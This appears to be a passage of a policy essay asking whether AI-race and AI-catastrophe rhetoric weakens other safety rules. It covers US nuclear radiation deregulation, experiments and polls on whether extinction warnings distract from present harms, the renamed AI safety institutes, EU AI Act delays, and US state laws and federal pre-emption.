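The officers described pressure from commanders to find more targets after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They also said the army had previously reserved such strikes on people's homes for senior militants, whom it checked much more carefully. If so, the army lowered a standard because of the war it was fighting. Neither a race with China nor the risk of extinction plays any part in these accounts.

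### Radiation limits and the duty to go below them

American nuclear regulation is a better place to look for displacement, because it sets numerical limits that companies must obey. A plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may expose a member of the public to at most 1 millisievert of radiation a year, about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources.

Regulators estimate the harm with the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. A common estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts. At the public limit, the added risk is:

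0.001 × 5% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure

This is half of Starr's upper bound of 1 in 10,000, so the limit alone is not especially strict. Most of the strictness comes from a second rule, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Like the similar British principle, this rule applies even to plants already within the limit.

To judge whether a safety measure is reasonable, the NRC's guidance has operators compare its cost with theValue of the radiation dose it avoids, at about $5,200 per person-rem (10 millisieverts to one person). Suppose extra shielding would cost $1 million and spare workers 50 person-rem. The benefit would be worth $260,000, so the operator could reasonably leave the shielding out. If the shielding cost only $100,000, the operator should install it.

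### The orders of May 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also required the commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any radiation dose raises cancer risk in proportion to its size, and the principle of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The commission had until February 2026 to propose new rules and until November 2026 to complete them.

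The Department of Energy, which regulates its own sites, acted sooner. Another of the orders allows it to approve test reactors without an NRC licence. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright removed ALARA from the department's rules, citing the scientific evidence and the burden on the industry. NPR reported the same month that the department had also cut hundreds of pages from the safety and security requirements for its test reactors and shown the new version to companies but not to the public.

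In this case, an agency dropped a written standard that was in force. In the order on the NRC, Trump said that nuclear energy would free America from dependence on geopolitical rivals and supply energy-hungry industries such as AI. He also argued that the commission's radiation models were unscientific and that its protection against remote risks was not worth the drawbacks. His order on reactors for national security goes further on AI by treating data centres at Energy Department sites as defence facilities. Trump did not cite the risk of an AI catastrophe in any of these arguments.

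*Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, argues that officials and companies are using AI's demand for power and the race with China to undermine nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf defend the radiation standards and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence from the White House. They also oppose using generative AI to write licensing documents more quickly, because engineers discover problems while doing a safety analysis and could skip that work if a machine wrote the document.

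The orders support part of the charge, since Trump cited AI and foreign rivals in the texts that started the changes. But data centres would need electricity even if China had no AI industry, and a government might want reactors to supply them for purely commercial reasons.

Pressure to relax nuclear safety rules is also older than the AI boom. Opponents of the linear no-threshold model petitioned the NRC to abandon it in 2015, and the commission refused in 2021. Congress ordered faster and more flexible licensing in 2019, and again in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. At the start of 2025, Trump told agencies in every field to remove ten rules for each one they added. AI probably made nuclear reform more urgent and easier to defend, but many of its supporters would have wanted it anyway.

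### Were the old limits too strict?

If the limits did more harm than good, weakening them could be right whatever the motive. Critics point out that nobody has observed extra cancers at doses close to natural background levels. About four in ten people develop cancer at some point, so an added risk of 1 in 20,000 would be almost impossible to detect. Critics also think ALARA works as a ratchet in practice, because whenever a plant finds a way to save money, more protection becomes "reasonable".

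The best argument for looser nuclear safety rules is that the alternatives to nuclear power can be deadlier. Per unit of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people, mostly through air pollution, even when nuclear power's toll includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rule that prevents one radiation death but keeps a coal plant open may cause many more deaths than it prevents.

But the evidence for the linear model is better than its critics suggest. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose roughly in proportion to dose, including at fairly low doses. Such studies can't rule out every other cause, but they give regulators little reason to assume that small doses are harmless.

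Someone can also accept the linear model's estimate of harm and still think ALARA requires spending too much to prevent it. Britain's guidelines on tolerable risk treat an annual risk of death below about one in a million as broadly acceptable, and regulators there seldom press for further reductions. The NRC could adopt a similar floor without claiming that low doses are safe.

A fixed dose limit with no duty to reduce exposure further would be simpler to enforce, but an operator just under the limit could refuse a cheap improvement that would spare its workers much radiation.

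## Attention to present harms in public opinion and law

Many researchers who study discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job loss complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. This is plausible because newspapers, legislators and foundations have limited attention, but worry about one danger of a technology can also make people more alert to its others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and disputes several, including the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. According to the paper, a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting burst of development made people worry about extinction.

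### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint on individuals in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. In the second, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how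 significant it would be. In the third, they rated all three.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the third study did not clearly confirm this. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

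One result supports the complaint. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the third study makes a large distraction effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

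Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. And participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, while a legislative committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose among them.

Other surveys suggest that the public doesn't treat the two kinds of harm as rivals. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters when AI companies should be liable. About 70% said they should be if a model persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning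 organisations and wanted to find effective messages, but if they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms.

### Lawmakers' time and funders' money

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that catastrophic warnings simply distract individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such warnings change what institutions discuss, fund and regulate.

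The evidence from 2023, when these warnings first became prominent, is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as dangerous weapons. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

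These figures can't show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT made every AI topic more prominent, so groups working on bias might have received even more money if no one had issued the warnings. The Ford grant also came only a few months after them, too soon for most foundations to change their priorities. A better test would track hearing time, staff and grants for several years and compare AI with other technologies that raise similar civil-rights problems.

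### Does mentioning China reduce support for safety rules?

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way for America to beat China in AI was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

An experiment published in January 2019 tested arguments of this kind. The researchers behind GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* told every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a message urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and others read warnings that a race could cause a catastrophic war. Everyone rated two statements:

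- The United States should put more money into military AI "to make sure it doesn't fall behind China's", at the risk of worsening the race.
- It should make a serious effort at cooperation with China "to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race", at the cost of some American advantages if necessary. Common safety standards were one example of cooperation.

The message in favour of racing had little effect. One of the warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, lowered agreement with the first statement by 27%. But the control group had also heard about the arms race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning a race. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation, but not domestic safety rules.

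Pollsters have since asked more directly about safety and speed, but have worded their questions very differently. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup question that did not mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News question that did mention it. TIME published a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about limits on AI, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader.

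| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Develop AI "as quickly as possible", even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
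| TIME | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, with "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, before raising China | Limit rapid AI development | Allow rapid AI development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | Limit AI development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

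Caution was equally popular in the Gallup and Fox News polls, so naming China in a question may not matter much by itself. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence that dwelling on China matters, because support for limits fell by 16 points, about a quarter of its original level, though half of respondents still wanted them. But the summary is undated and describes no control group, and people sometimes change an answer simply because the pollster asks again.

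A national-security argument may also divide people by party. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by a progressive advocacy group, first asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Voters said yes by 52% to 35%, and Republicans by 47% to 41%. The pollsters then described a Republican plan to block such laws through the annual defence bill, saying that Republicans considered AI progress "essential for American national security" and Democrats considered the plan unrelated to defence. Voters opposed the plan by 48% to 30%, almost the same margin as before, but Republicans supported it by 44% to 32%. The party labels may explain the Republican shift better than the security argument does.

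More recent polls find that Americans want both safety and a lead over China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same of protecting workers, and slightly under half say it of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people want AI development slowed but also want America to develop AI faster than China.

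Polls that make voters choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China have had mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead. But a Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found voters split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63% thought AI might really destroy humanity.

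Many Americans may also misjudge how much the country would lose by slowing AI development. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought America was. In most tests of released models, American models do better than Chinese ones. People who knew this might accept stricter rules more readily, or they might become more eager to protect the lead.

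An experiment in China provides more direct evidence about a present harm. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* found that internet users were more willing to share personal data after being reminded of the AI rivalry with America or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Talk of a race can therefore make people less protective of their privacy, though what they say in an experiment may differ from what they do, and Chinese law need not follow their preferences.

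### The renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding plan had included AI's effects on society, but the government now said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore moved away from one present harm and towards others. It had never regulated anyone, and Britain's laws against discrimination did not change. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would stay the same.

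The American institute changed more. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions for its research partners dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and called for reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign AI, and to resist burdensome regulation abroad.

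The administration was hostile to diversity programmes and to regulation across the government, which explains the American institute's loss of the words "fairness" and "safety" better than catastrophic-risk claims do. The institute did keep some catastrophic risks in its remit when it dropped fairness, as critics of those claims would expect, but it would be odd for officials to remove "safety" too if the claims had driven the change. Competition with other countries also played a part, since Lutnick wanted the centre to help preserve American dominance.

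### The EU's delayed rules

The European Union has delayed rules on present harms while enforcing rules that cover catastrophes. Its AI Act treats software as high-risk when, for example, employers use it to sort job applicants or banks use it to judge borrowers. Makers of such software must check their data for bias and let a person oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

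In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of control. The rules also extend beyond catastrophic risks, requiring all developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright.

Industry lobbying explains part of this. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay both sets of rules for two years, but they won a delay only for the high-risk rules. The Commission said that companies could not comply with those rules until technical standards were ready, and the standards were late. For general-purpose models, it had already published a code of practice.

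Cost also matters, because the high-risk rules affect a very large number of businesses, whereas the duties on systemic risk affect a few wealthy developers. The Commission presented the wider package as a way to make European companies more competitive, so economic rivalry helped to weaken the timetable. Fear of extinction barely appears in the reasons given.

The Omnibus also strengthened protection against one present harm. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal at the start of the year by making sexualised images of real people. Legislators could act quickly because the victims were easy to identify and few businesses would openly defend the practice.

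### Catastrophe and discrimination laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups both with Illinois' SB 315 as measures with the same core priorities.

Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent biased decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

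The two kinds of law differ greatly in cost, which could also explain the contrast that looks like displacement. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which already test their models and publish safety policies. Colorado's original law would have applied to employers, lenders, hospitals and landlords throughout the state. Governor Jared Polis complained about the burden on business when he signed it.

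Bills on catastrophic risk that would have been costly for developers have also been vetoed or weakened. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that the bill's successors left out some of its most controversial parts, such as developers' liability. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of some dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only in a form closer to California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Industry lobbying weakened laws on both present and catastrophic harms, and the catastrophe laws that survived require fairly little.

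States that have acted on catastrophic AI risk have also acted on discrimination and job loss. California extended its employment-discrimination rules to automated hiring tools two days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk. Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict automated firing in October 2025, but California has since banned employers from firing workers based on an AI system's decision alone. Illinois's ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026.

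### Federal pre-emption

Congress could remove many of these protections through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted by Mahoning Matters. The ban would have blocked state laws on both catastrophes and biased hiring software. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed it, although the group campaigns on children's safety and had opposed the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to revive it in the defence bill failed that winter.

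President Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025. He cited foreign rivals, as he had in his nuclear orders, and said that America was racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. He criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is the best evidence that rhetoric about an AI race can threaten a law on present harms. But Trump also objected that Colorado's law might force models to give false answers, which is unrelated to China. He did not cite the risk of extinction, and he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

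Companies also have commercial reasons to want pre-emption. TechNet (2025), an industry group, complained that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in a year, many with incompatible requirements. It also publicised a poll in which 70% of voters worried that China could win the AI race. A single set of rules would save money for a company that operates in every state, regardless of competition from China.

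A federal catastrophe law could still displace discrimination laws if Congress attached broad pre-emption to it. CSIS reports that the state catastrophe laws are already inspiring a possible federal bill. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, warned that a proposed bill would let companies argue that state protections against racial, gender or age bias counted as regulation of model development, which the bill would reserve for the federal government. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the bill's final wording and on how courts read it. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the law leaves state civil-rights protections in place.
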